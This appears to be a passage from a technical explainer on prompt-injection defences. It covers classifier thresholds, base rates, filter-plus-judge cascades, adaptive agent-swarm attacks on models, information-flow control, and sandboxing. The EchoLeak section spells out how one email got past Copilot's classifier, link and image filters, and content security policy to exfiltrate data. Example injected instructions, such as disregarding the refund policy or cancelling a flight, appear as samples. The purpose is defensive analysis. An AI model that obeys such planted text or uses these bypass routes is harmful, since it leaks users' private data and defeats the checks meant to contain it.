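It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the airline's classifier has only two features, each of which is 1 if present in the message and 0 if absent. The first is a claim that the message comes from the airline's own system, and its weight is 2.5. The second is a request for the assistant to disregard something, and its weight is 2. The constant b is −3.

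| Message | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the baggage allowance | −3 | 0.05 |
| Asks the assistant to ignore her last message because she meant Tuesday | −1 | 0.27 |
| Claims to come from the airline's system and asks the assistant to disregard the refund policy | 1.5 | 0.82 |

During training, the program calculates a penalty for each example, which is −ln(score) if the text is hostile and −ln(1 − score) if it is harmless. A hostile text that scores 0.27 gets a penalty of 1.31, while one that scores 0.82 gets only 0.20. The program adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the total penalty.

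Real classifiers use far more features. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares several kinds of classifier. The simplest counts words and pairs of words. Another starts from an embedding of the whole text. The most elaborate ones fine-tune a small language model, so that training shapes the features as well as the weights. Akinrele and Gowda trained their classifiers on 694 prompts, chose settings using another 149, and tested on 149 more.

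A threshold turns the score into a decision. Many detectors flag anything above 0.5 by default. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets the threshold more carefully, at the 99th percentile of scores for a collection of harmless texts, so that about 1% of them would raise a false alarm. *SearchInject* (2026), which screens search results for planted pages, chose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while quarantining at most 0.5% of harmless ones. This threshold, about 0.974, caught 80.4% of the planted pages in the data used to set it, but a page that scores 0.95 passes. The paper warns that the 0.5% limit may not hold on new data.

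The harmless texts used to set a classifier's threshold should resemble the messages it will receive in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to bypass a model's safety training. It sets each detector's threshold twice, once on 200 curated prompts and once on messages from real users. An airline could set its threshold on last month's passenger messages, after checking them for attacks.

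### What the user wants and what the text contains

Some classifiers assess what the user wants. Others, usually called injection detectors, check whether a text contains an attack, whoever supplied it. If a passenger asks how to claim for a delay that never happened, a classifier of users' aims could stop her, but an injection detector would miss the request because it contains no injection. An injection detector could stop a hotel receipt that contains an injection, while a classifier of users' aims would miss it if the passenger who forwarded it only wanted his money back. A user who asks whether the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection could trigger either kind of classifier, because the question uses the vocabulary of an attack.

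A classifier of users' aims only has to read what the passenger types. An injection detector also has to read every receipt, help page and tool result before the model does, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. If a task involves 20 harmless tool results and the detector wrongly flags 1% of such results, it will interrupt

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of harmless tasks, assuming its errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for agents, therefore also counts the share of harmless tasks in which a detector flags at least one result.

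Training data often mixes requests for harmful material with attempts to override a model's instructions, as in Akinrele and Gowda's examples of hostile prompts. A classifier trained on that mixture may learn to react to dangerous subjects, which would do little to help it catch a politely worded instruction in a receipt. Detecting an attack also differs from preventing harm. *Beyond AUROC* found by manual audit that the labels in two popular benchmarks did not reliably identify harm that someone could act on, so it measures only how many attack prompts a detector catches.

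### Removing, rewriting and marking

If a classifier flags the hotel receipt, the airline can block it, but the passenger may need the information in it. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), sanitisation should neutralise malicious instructions while keeping as much relevant, harmless text as possible. If the receipt lists a room charge of $180 and a cancellation fee of $40, followed by a sentence telling the assistant to cancel the guest's flight, sanitisation would aim to neutralise that sentence and keep both charges.

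| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Removal | The charge and the fee |
| Rewriting | A new sentence saying that the guest paid $180 and a $40 fee |
| Marking | All three items, labelled as content from outside the airline |

The sentence-relation method decides what to remove by using a model to judge whether each sentence supports the user's task, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses written rules. It removes forged headers that make it look as if someone else has started speaking, and puts a harmless placeholder in place of text that addresses the agent about its task. It also removes any claim in a document that a payee's account has changed. This stops a familiar kind of invoice fraud, but it would also delay payment to a hotel that really had changed banks.

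SPILLWAY's sanitiser does a different job from the separate checks that block harmful actions. Even if those checks stop every harmful action, a model that has read an injection may keep working towards the attacker's goal and neglect the user's request. The airline's rule engine has the same limitation, since it can refuse to cancel the flight but cannot get the assistant back to the hotel claim.

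Rewriting usually means asking a second model for a clean version of the text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives a prompt that instructs this model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and return the text without any suspected instructions. The second model also reads the hostile text, so an injection can target it. The model can also get a figure wrong, so the airline should not calculate a payment from a rewritten receipt.

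Rewriting can also make text easier to check. AgentTrust, Yang's system for screening an agent's actions, translates disguised commands into plain ones, applies its rules to every version and keeps the most severe verdict. In a test on 630 actions, AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones with this step and 15.7% without it.

Marking loses no information and adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the model treats text according to its source markers. That is a weak assumption, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style influenced gpt-oss-20b more than the text's source markers did.

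### Why most flagged prompts are harmless

Suppose the airline's assistant receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its classifier flags 95% of the hostile prompts and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

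950 ÷ 10,940 ≈ 8.7%.

If the airline refuses every flagged prompt, it turns away more than ten legitimate messages for each attack it stops. Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise the share of flagged prompts that are attacks to only 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A vendor that advertises 95% detection without giving a false positive rate therefore omits the more important number.

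*PIDS-Bench* (2026) did the same calculation with the measured error rates of two detectors. When one prompt in ten was hostile, 89.3% of the first detector's flags were correct, but when one in 1,000 was hostile, only 7.0% were. The second detector's figure fell from 81.3% to 3.8%.

The meaning of a score also depends on how rare planted pages are. *SearchInject* trained its model as if planted and ordinary pages were equally common. If a score of 0.95 is accurate for that mixture, the odds that the page is planted are 19 to 1. If only one page in 1,000 is planted, the odds fall to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. This makes a threshold as high as 0.974 less lenient than it sounds.

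The airline has alternatives to refusing every message it flags. Staff could read them, but 10,940 messages at a minute each would take about 180 hours. The airline could instead let the assistant answer a flagged message but withhold the tools that change bookings until the passenger confirms the request on an ordinary web form. A false alarm would then delay an honest passenger by a minute or two.

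### How detection changes with the traffic

The example assumes fixed error rates, but in practice they change with the prompts. In a May 2026 study, Akinrele and Gowda tested detectors on prompts like their training data and on three unfamiliar collections. One paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Another paired injections with harmless prompts containing suspicious words such as "ignore". The third was a general benchmark of injections. The table compares DeBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned, with the injection scanner in LLM Guard, a widely available security toolkit they used as supplied.

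| Test prompts | DeBERTa, attacks caught at 1% false positives | DeBERTa, at 5% | LLM Guard, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 74% | 94% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
| General injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 33% |

A detector that catches 94% of attacks in its developer's tests may therefore catch fewer than a third in use. The comparison on familiar prompts is unfair because LLM Guard never saw the training data. On the look-alike set, however, LLM Guard scored many harmless prompts higher than the real attacks, so a threshold high enough to limit false alarms to 5% let through nearly every attack, and one that limited them to 1% let through all of them. It beat the fine-tuned models on the general benchmark, so no single result is a fair measure of its performance.

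No detector was best on every test set. When errors on harmless and hostile prompts were weighted equally, the detector that only counted words did best on the look-alikes, probably because the attacks in that set used distinctive vocabulary. DeBERTa's 60% is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. There were only 694 training examples, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal.

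Even these figures are somewhat too favourable to the detectors. Akinrele and Gowda set the thresholds for 1% and 5% false positives on the same test prompts they used to measure detection, whereas an airline has to choose its threshold before the messages arrive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also sets its thresholds on its test prompts, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Akinrele and Gowda attribute much of the loss to scores that rank prompts reasonably well but don't suit a strict threshold, although they did not test this directly.

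### Adding a second check

A language model can judge cases that simpler filters handle badly. Yang compared two versions of AgentTrust, which screens commands and other actions instead of prompts but faces the same trade-off. The first version uses only 170 written rules. In the second, a language model also reviews every action that the rules don't block outright, and the system applies the stricter of the two verdicts.

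| Test | Version | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms on safe actions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| 300 actions | Rules and judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| 630 actions | Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% |
| 630 actions | Rules and judge | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% |

Yang counts a dangerous action as missed if AgentTrust allowed it or only warned about it when it should have blocked it. He counts any verdict other than permission on a safe action as a false alarm, so some false alarms are only warnings.

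The judge cut missed attacks by a factor of about 7 in the smaller test and 21 in the larger one, but the share of correct verdicts fell. The larger test has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones, which contradicts Yang's explanation that safe actions outnumber dangerous ones. The percentages imply that the judge prevented about 21 misses and added about five false alarms in that test, while the total number of wrong verdicts rose from about 29 to 60. Most of the new errors must therefore be of a kind not included in either error column, such as blocking an action that deserved only a warning. A company that cares mainly about missed attacks would do better to ignore the last column.

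The rules' results on the 630 actions are inflated because Yang added rules after seeing which actions they missed. His rules did much worse on the held-out cloud actions in his other test. The judge is also slow. In the smaller test, the median check took about 1.5 seconds with it and less than 2 milliseconds without it. In a pilot, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules gave a warning or were unsure. This kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks and added only about 30% as many false alarms.

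Yang's full version sends the judge whatever the rules did not block. To save money, a designer can instead build a cascade, in which a cheap first filter passes clean-looking inputs straight to the main model and sends only suspicious ones to the judge. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested a cascade on a simulated robot that takes instructions from text in its surroundings, using a keyword and pattern filter followed by a language model as the judge. Across 19 disguised instructions, tried 30 times each, 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%) redirected the robot. The first filter had classed all 58 as clean, so the judge never received them.

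If the first filter catches a share d₁ of attacks and the judge confirms a share d₂ of those it receives, the cascade catches

d₁ × d₂.

If the first filter catches 95% of attacks, even a perfect judge cannot raise the detection rate above 95%, and a judge that correctly identifies 95% of the attacks passed to it lowers the rate to about 90%. The judge helps by reducing false alarms. In the airline example, if it cleared 90% of the 9,990 harmless prompts that the first filter flagged, about 47% of the remaining flags would be real attacks, compared with 8.7% before.

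Running both checks on every input and blocking whatever either one flags lets fewer attacks through but raises more false alarms. If each check misses 5% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks pass both, but false alarms nearly double. In practice the errors are usually related, because developers train many detectors on similar examples.

An operator can also lower the first filter's threshold so that more inputs reach the judge. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that combinations of a filter and a judge missed at most 1% of attacks only when the filter sent the judge a very high share of all inputs, which removes most of the saving.

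Dorzhiev reports no false alarms, but he tested only 20 harmless commands. A filter that wrongly blocked 14% of such commands would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the 20. Dorzhiev's filter also blocks any message that mentions both of the robot's destinations. Each harmless command mentioned only one, so the test could not show whether the robot would refuse a harmless request to carry something from one destination to the other.

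A judge that reasons at length creates another weakness. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text can make it reason for much longer, which forces the operator to choose between failing open and failing closed.

### Fifty attempts

A filter that lets through 5% of attacks sounds strong until the attacker tries again. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

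1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

It is already above half after 14 attempts. For an attack to succeed, the model must also follow the text that passed the filter, and the rule engine must allow the tool call.

The assumption of independence can make this estimate too high or too low. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so sending one message 50 times achieves no more than sending it once. Small variations on one idea may also fail together. The 5% might also be an average over very different attackers. If one attacker in 20 knows a phrasing that always passes and the other 19 never find one, still only 5% of attackers get through after 50 attempts.

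An adaptive attacker shifts the estimate the other way, because someone who sees which messages fail can drop the losing ideas and improve the promising ones, making later attempts more likely to succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, including marking and several detectors, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

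### How well models resist on their own

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, which leaves less for filters to catch. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a test of how well this training resists persistent attackers. The team built 100 synthetic scenarios in which a model uses tools to complete a user's task and the attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attack succeeds if the model's next step is a specific, unrelated tool call with the correct details. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record some blood-pressure readings.

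The goals are harmless on purpose. A model might refuse to delete a user's files because it recognises the danger, without noticing that the instruction came from the wrong source. Recording blood pressure isn't dangerous, so the model has to reject that instruction because of its source.

The attacker consisted of 16 language-model agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could test up to 20 versions of the injected text, for a total of 320 queries. After each query, the agent saw a score that gave partial credit, for example for the right tool with the wrong details. The agents also shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so the results for those models measure the resistance of the models alone.

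| Defending model | Scenarios resisted after 150 queries | Scenarios resisted at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These figures are for the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, and they differ greatly from results on older attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks people wrote for the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest, succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Researchers replay those attacks against newer models without revising them, so a low score shows that a model resists known attacks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also looked safe in Noor and Jiang's tests with fixed injections, but when the attacker could revise its text,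 each model resisted it in one scenario of 100.

A resistance rate also depends on how capable the attacker is. Within 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three Flash models, and its resistance fell to 87% only when the attacker was as capable as itself. The stronger attacker was better at making its tool call look like a step that the user's task required. A sanitiser that keeps sentences related to the task might well keep a sentence requesting such a call. A company that tests its assistant with today's attackers should therefore expect resistance to fall as attackers get better models, even if the assistant stays the same.

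The results also give a way to check the independence assumption. If each query had the same chance of success in every scenario, resistance of 87% after 150 queries would imply

0.87^(320 ÷ 150) ≈ 74%

after 320. The measured figure was 66%, as one would expect if the agents were learning, though with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance. Another comparison gives stronger evidence. When Gemini 4 Argon's agents started with no stored tactics and could not save any, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of attacks at 150 queries. When they could save whatever worked and reuse it in later scenarios, it resisted 5%.

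An airline's assistant does not show a real attacker how close a failed prompt came to working, and the airline can limit how many messages an account sends. But an attacker who knows which model the airline uses can practise on it elsewhere.

In a smaller test, the researchers left Google's external defences on. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 got an injection past both the defences and Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using up to 25 queries per scenario. The researchers did not repeat the test with the defences off, so it does not show how much the defences contributed.

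### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Critics worry that developers who install a filter will neglect other safeguards. Nasr and colleagues argue that success on fixed tests gives "a false sense of security", and that adding more detectors does not solve the underlying problem. An airline that believed its classifier stopped 95% of attacks might let the assistant issue refunds without checking who owns the booking. Yang gives a similar warning about AgentTrust and tells users to keep sandboxes, limited permissions, activity logs and human review of anything irreversible. In 2025, the EchoLeak attack evaded classifiers in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

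Defenders of filters point out that most attackers are not 16 cooperating agents. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In the airline example, the classifier reduces the hostile prompts that later defences must handle from 1,000 to 50. It also forces attackers to make more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the classifier, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one message through, and 200 to succeed once if the model obeys one in ten of the messages that pass. The DeepMind results also support the case for filters. Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 by the end of the budget, so an attacker who had to stop early would have achieved much less.

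Repeated flags also give the airline stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. If an honest passenger sends ten messages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 9,000. An attacker whose messages are flagged 95% of the time will almost certainly reach three. The airline could therefore ignore isolated flags and restrict an account after the third. This would catch clumsy attackers and inconvenience few other people, although a passenger whose normal way of writing resembles an attack could be flagged repeatedly. It would do little against someone with hundreds of accounts, and it would not stop someone who writes a poisoned receipt, because they don't need an account.

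The critics' warning is strongest when the filter is the only defence. The rule engine also checks refunds, so a missed attack there does the airline little harm and the filter mainly saves work. The text that the model writes often has no such check, which is how most of the successful attacks got past Sapien and LeanGuard. A filter that misses 5% of those attacks may let nearly 5% succeed, and an airline has more reason to limit what its assistant can promise than to look for a slightly better classifier.

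## EchoLeak: one email against several layers of defence

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work that is separate from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The flaw let an outsider steal a company's private data by sending an employee one email. The attack got past the injection classifier that screened incoming text and all the further defences meant to stop a leak if the classifier missed something.

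Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The team published the details only after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

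GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records severity scores for the flaw of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the victim. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and slightly affect integrity as well as confidentiality. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, but three days after publication it had recorded no exploitation. According to Aim Labs' own account, Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft also confirmed that no customers were affected.

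### How a stranger's email reached private files

To answer an employee's question, Copilot first searches her mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, then gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The search selects passages by subject, so a stranger's email can end up in the model's input beside a confidential contract. An attacker who cannot use Copilot can therefore still add text to its model's input by emailing an employee, as a dishonest hotel could by contributing a page to the airline's help system.

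Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. She did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many workplace subjects.

Once the model had read the email, the attacker could obtain anything else in its input. Ravia lists the chat history, any files or messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company.

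### The four layers

The first layer was the classifier, which relied on instructions for an AI looking different from instructions for a person. Aim Labs' email read like ordinary guidance for the employee, and the classifier let it through. Genuine work emails often contain instructions, so a classifier strict enough to catch Aim Labs' email might have blocked many of them too. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic injections to train classifiers on.

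If the model followed the email's instructions, its reply could include a link to the attacker's server with private data written into the address. The second layer was therefore a filter that removed links to outside websites before the employee saw the reply. Copilot's replies used Markdown, a notation for formatting text that offers several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some that the program displaying the reply treated as links. Claude Code had a similar fault, in which its permission checker and the shell interpreted the same command differently.

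A link sends data only when someone clicks it, but a browser loads images automatically, and each request sends the server any data in the image's address. The third layer was meant to remove external images before the browser could load them, but it used the same kind of filter as the second layer and had the same gap.

The fourth layer was a content security policy, a list of web addresses from which the browser could load images. This protection depended on permitted addresses not forwarding requests elsewhere. But the list included many of Microsoft's services, and one of them would fetch an outside address on a user's behalf. The browser contacted that service, which passed the request and the private data on to the attacker's server.

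Copilot would normally have named the email as a source, and the employee might still have noticed something odd. But Aim Labs found that the email could also make the model leave that reference out.

### Why the layers failed together

The classifier was a trained model, while the other layers were fixed rules in ordinary code. The rules probably ran exactly as written, but they failed because each checked only a proxy for what Microsoft wanted to prevent. The classifier examined the email's wording, the filters examined the reply's notation, and the browser examined the server's name. No layer checked whether a stranger's email had caused the contents of a private file to leave the company.

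Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates also makes the defence look stronger than it is. If each of four layers independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 would pass all four. But a gap in a fixed rule stays open until someone repairs it. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and keep the parts that worked, needs on average ten attempts per layer, or about 40 in total. Aim Labs worked in roughly this way. Its first version of the attack needed the employee to click a link, another needed her to accept an invitation, and the last needed neither.

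Reddy and Gujral recommend stronger versions of these layers and several new ones, such as scanning replies for secrets. They ran no experiments, so their table of which defences would have worked is a prediction. They argue in the text that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used outside emails to answer questions about internal matters, but their table marks this defence as unable to stop the leak. The text is more convincing, because the attacker's instructions would not have reached the model. However, this defence would also prevent Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's own contract.

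Willison (2025) argues that any system is open to this kind of theft if it combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for an outsider's text that makes a model use private data from elsewhere in its input. Willison doubts that a new term is needed, because models have never been able to take proper account of where their text came from. On either view, something other than the model has to track where each piece of text came from.

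### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through every step. The idea dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common labels for agents. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

A confidentiality label can also list the people allowed to read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how such labels combine. If one file is open to Ana, Ben and Carla, and another to Ben, Carla and Dev, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both files are. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a model's answer, so the code assumes that all of them did:

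```
source(answer)  = untrusted, if any input is untrusted
readers(answer) = the people allowed to read every input
```

The EchoLeak data would have carried these labels:

| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | Trusted | The employee |
| The outsider's email | Untrusted | The outsider and the employee |
| An internal file | Trusted | The company's staff |
| The model's reply, based on all three | Untrusted | The employee |
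| The request for an image, with data from the file in its address | Untrusted | The employee |

The last row is the leak. The request would deliver the data to the outsider, who is not on the list of readers, and an untrusted email influenced it. A rule for this case could be:

```
REFUSE  to send data outside the company
IF      the data is private
AND     untrusted text influenced the decision to send it
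```

The second condition allows legitimate sharing. If the employee asks an assistant to send a contract to a customer, and the assistant has read only trusted text, the system can assume that she meant to share it. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the system can no longer safely assume this.

This rule does not depend on how the email is phrased or how the reply writes its links, but it does depend on where the company applies it. Costa and colleagues normally check labels just before a tool call and treat a reply to the user as harmless. But in EchoLeak, the browser sent the data while displaying the reply, without needing a tool call. To stop the attack, Copilot would have had to check the reply as well, which their design allows, and treat every automatic image request as an outgoing message. A rule that exempted Microsoft's own addresses would have had the same gap as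 the fourth layer.

The refusal need not have made Copilot much less useful in this case, since it could have shown the employee its answer as plain text, without images or working links. The text might still have been wrong, because the email could influence what the model wrote.

The labels also have to be right. If an employee pastes part of a stranger's email into an internal document and the software labels the whole document as trusted, the rule no longer guards against the pasted text. Labels also track only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues point out that someone who can observe the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn a little from its choices. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

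### CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE

Once an agent reads one untrusted email, a strict rule may block most of what the agent tries to do next. Three systems deal with this problem differently.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the task before carrying it out, so text it reads along the way cannot determine its actions. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also protects the planning, but its model can revise the plan after each step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* traces both to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that plans never sees untrusted text, and a second model can read that text but has no tools.

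Suppose an employee asks for a summary of her three latest emails to be sent to a colleague. FIDES fetches the emails and stores their contents under placeholder names. The planning model receives only the placeholders. It calls the second model to summarise the contents, and FIDES stores the result under another placeholder. The planning model then calls the messaging tool to send that result to the colleague. An injection in an email may spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient, because the planning model never receives the email's text.

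Some tasks require the planner to use information from the emails. For example, the employee may want a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot insert a new instruction into it.

FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, leaves the agent's planning alone and checks its actions from outside. It records each message, tool call and result, and links each one to whatever may have influenced it. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for asking questions about stored facts. Language models can also draft them, but someone then has to check the drafts. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets a label travel along any number of links:

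```
An event is TAINTED if it is untrusted input
                    or depends on a TAINTED event
An event is SECRET  if it is sensitive input
                    or depends on a SECRET event
DENY an outside message that is both TAINTED and SECRET
```

This is the rule needed against EchoLeak. Under it, an email, a summary of the email and a message based on that summary are all tainted, however many agents handled them. Preconditions on single tools, like those in the airline tests, would need a similar record of these links to follow such a chain. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded links are complete.

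Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had to summarise a poisoned document and email the summary. With only a written instruction against leaking data, the agent sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With the Datalog rule, it sent none and completed the equivalent harmless task every time. Five trials are few, but the rule blocks this flow of data by design. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and current models would probably obey the injection less often.

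#### The cost in completed tasks

Both teams also ran GPT-4o, another old model, on AgentDojo. The task figures for Costa and colleagues below are unweighted averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. In all three of Palumbo and colleagues' configurations, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Study | Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
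|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 attacks | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Repeated request only | 14.1% of runs | 83.7% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | FORGE with FIDES's rules | 0.6% of runs | 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | FORGE with its own rules | 0.9% of runs | 62.5% |

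Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, by which they mean eight percentage points more than an agent under the same checks. Its completion rate is about 34 points lower than that of an agent with no checks. Many of the losses come from banking tasks in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, the same kind of task that Yu and colleagues' payment rule blocked. Others come from GPT-4o confusing the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks to confused placeholders.

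The reports of zero successful attacks also call for careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues marked a data type as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where the test put an injection. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and did not count attacks that only changed a text's wording.

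FORGE's rules are less strict about what the agent has read. They check whether the user requested this kind of action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. For example, if the employee names the recipient, the agent may write to that person even after reading a stranger's email. These looser rules explain most of the gap between 33.2% and 62.5%. The 33.2% comes from applying FIDES's rules to an ordinary agent, without the planner that hides untrusted text, so the gap doesn't show that FORGE completes almost twice as many tasks as FIDES. That test is closer to the 42% row than to the 50% row.

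Even with the looser rules, FORGE lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about 21 percentage points. In runs that contained an attack, the rate fell less, from 72.5% to 63.8%, because injections also distracted the agent when it ran without FORGE. FORGE did not lower success in customer service. On τ²-bench, where most decisions depend on stored records, it raised average success in the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, in line with what Hong and colleagues found.

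The 0.9% includes attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. Without them the figure is 0.2%, and the remaining successes were all in the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check in this test. In EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot also leaked data through its reply, so a company that copied the test's setup would leave that route unchecked.

### Later leaks from Copilot

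Microsoft repaired the gaps that Aim Labs had found, but researchers later found others. In June 2026, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported on SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws discovered by the security company Varonis. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar details and files. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described CoSnitch, another chain that Varonis found, which used malicious links and false entries in the assistant's memory.

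The closest parallel to EchoLeak is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. They came from the same team, Aim Labs, which had by then become part of Cato Networks. Each attack again began with an email that the victim never had to open. One followed the same pattern as EchoLeak but used a different Microsoft service. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), the browser loaded an image whose address contained private data, and Microsoft's search engine Bing relayed the data to the attacker.

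Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no cases where they were used against customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the repeated pattern supports it. The disclosures do not show whether such attacks are becoming harder to find, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts.

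The other two ReLeak routes sent data out without images, one through a link to a saved file and the other through code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that a sandbox failed to block outgoing traffic, contrary to its documentation.

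## Sandboxed runtimes for code that a model runs

A sandbox that fails to block outgoing traffic, as in ReLeak, is especially dangerous when a coding agent runs in it. These agents run commands that nobody has reviewed, often on a developer's computer, where they can reach passwords, signing keys and unpublished code. The sandbox has to limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

### From permission requests to a boundary

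Claude Code at first asked the developer for permission before most edits and commands. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent could work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

The figure counts interruptions, not attacks prevented, but interruptions matter for security because people stop reading questions that they see too often. Anthropic's later *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also says that users paid less attention as approvals piled up.

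The operating system enforces the sandbox, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and any programs they start have the same limits. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and prompts the developer about new ones.

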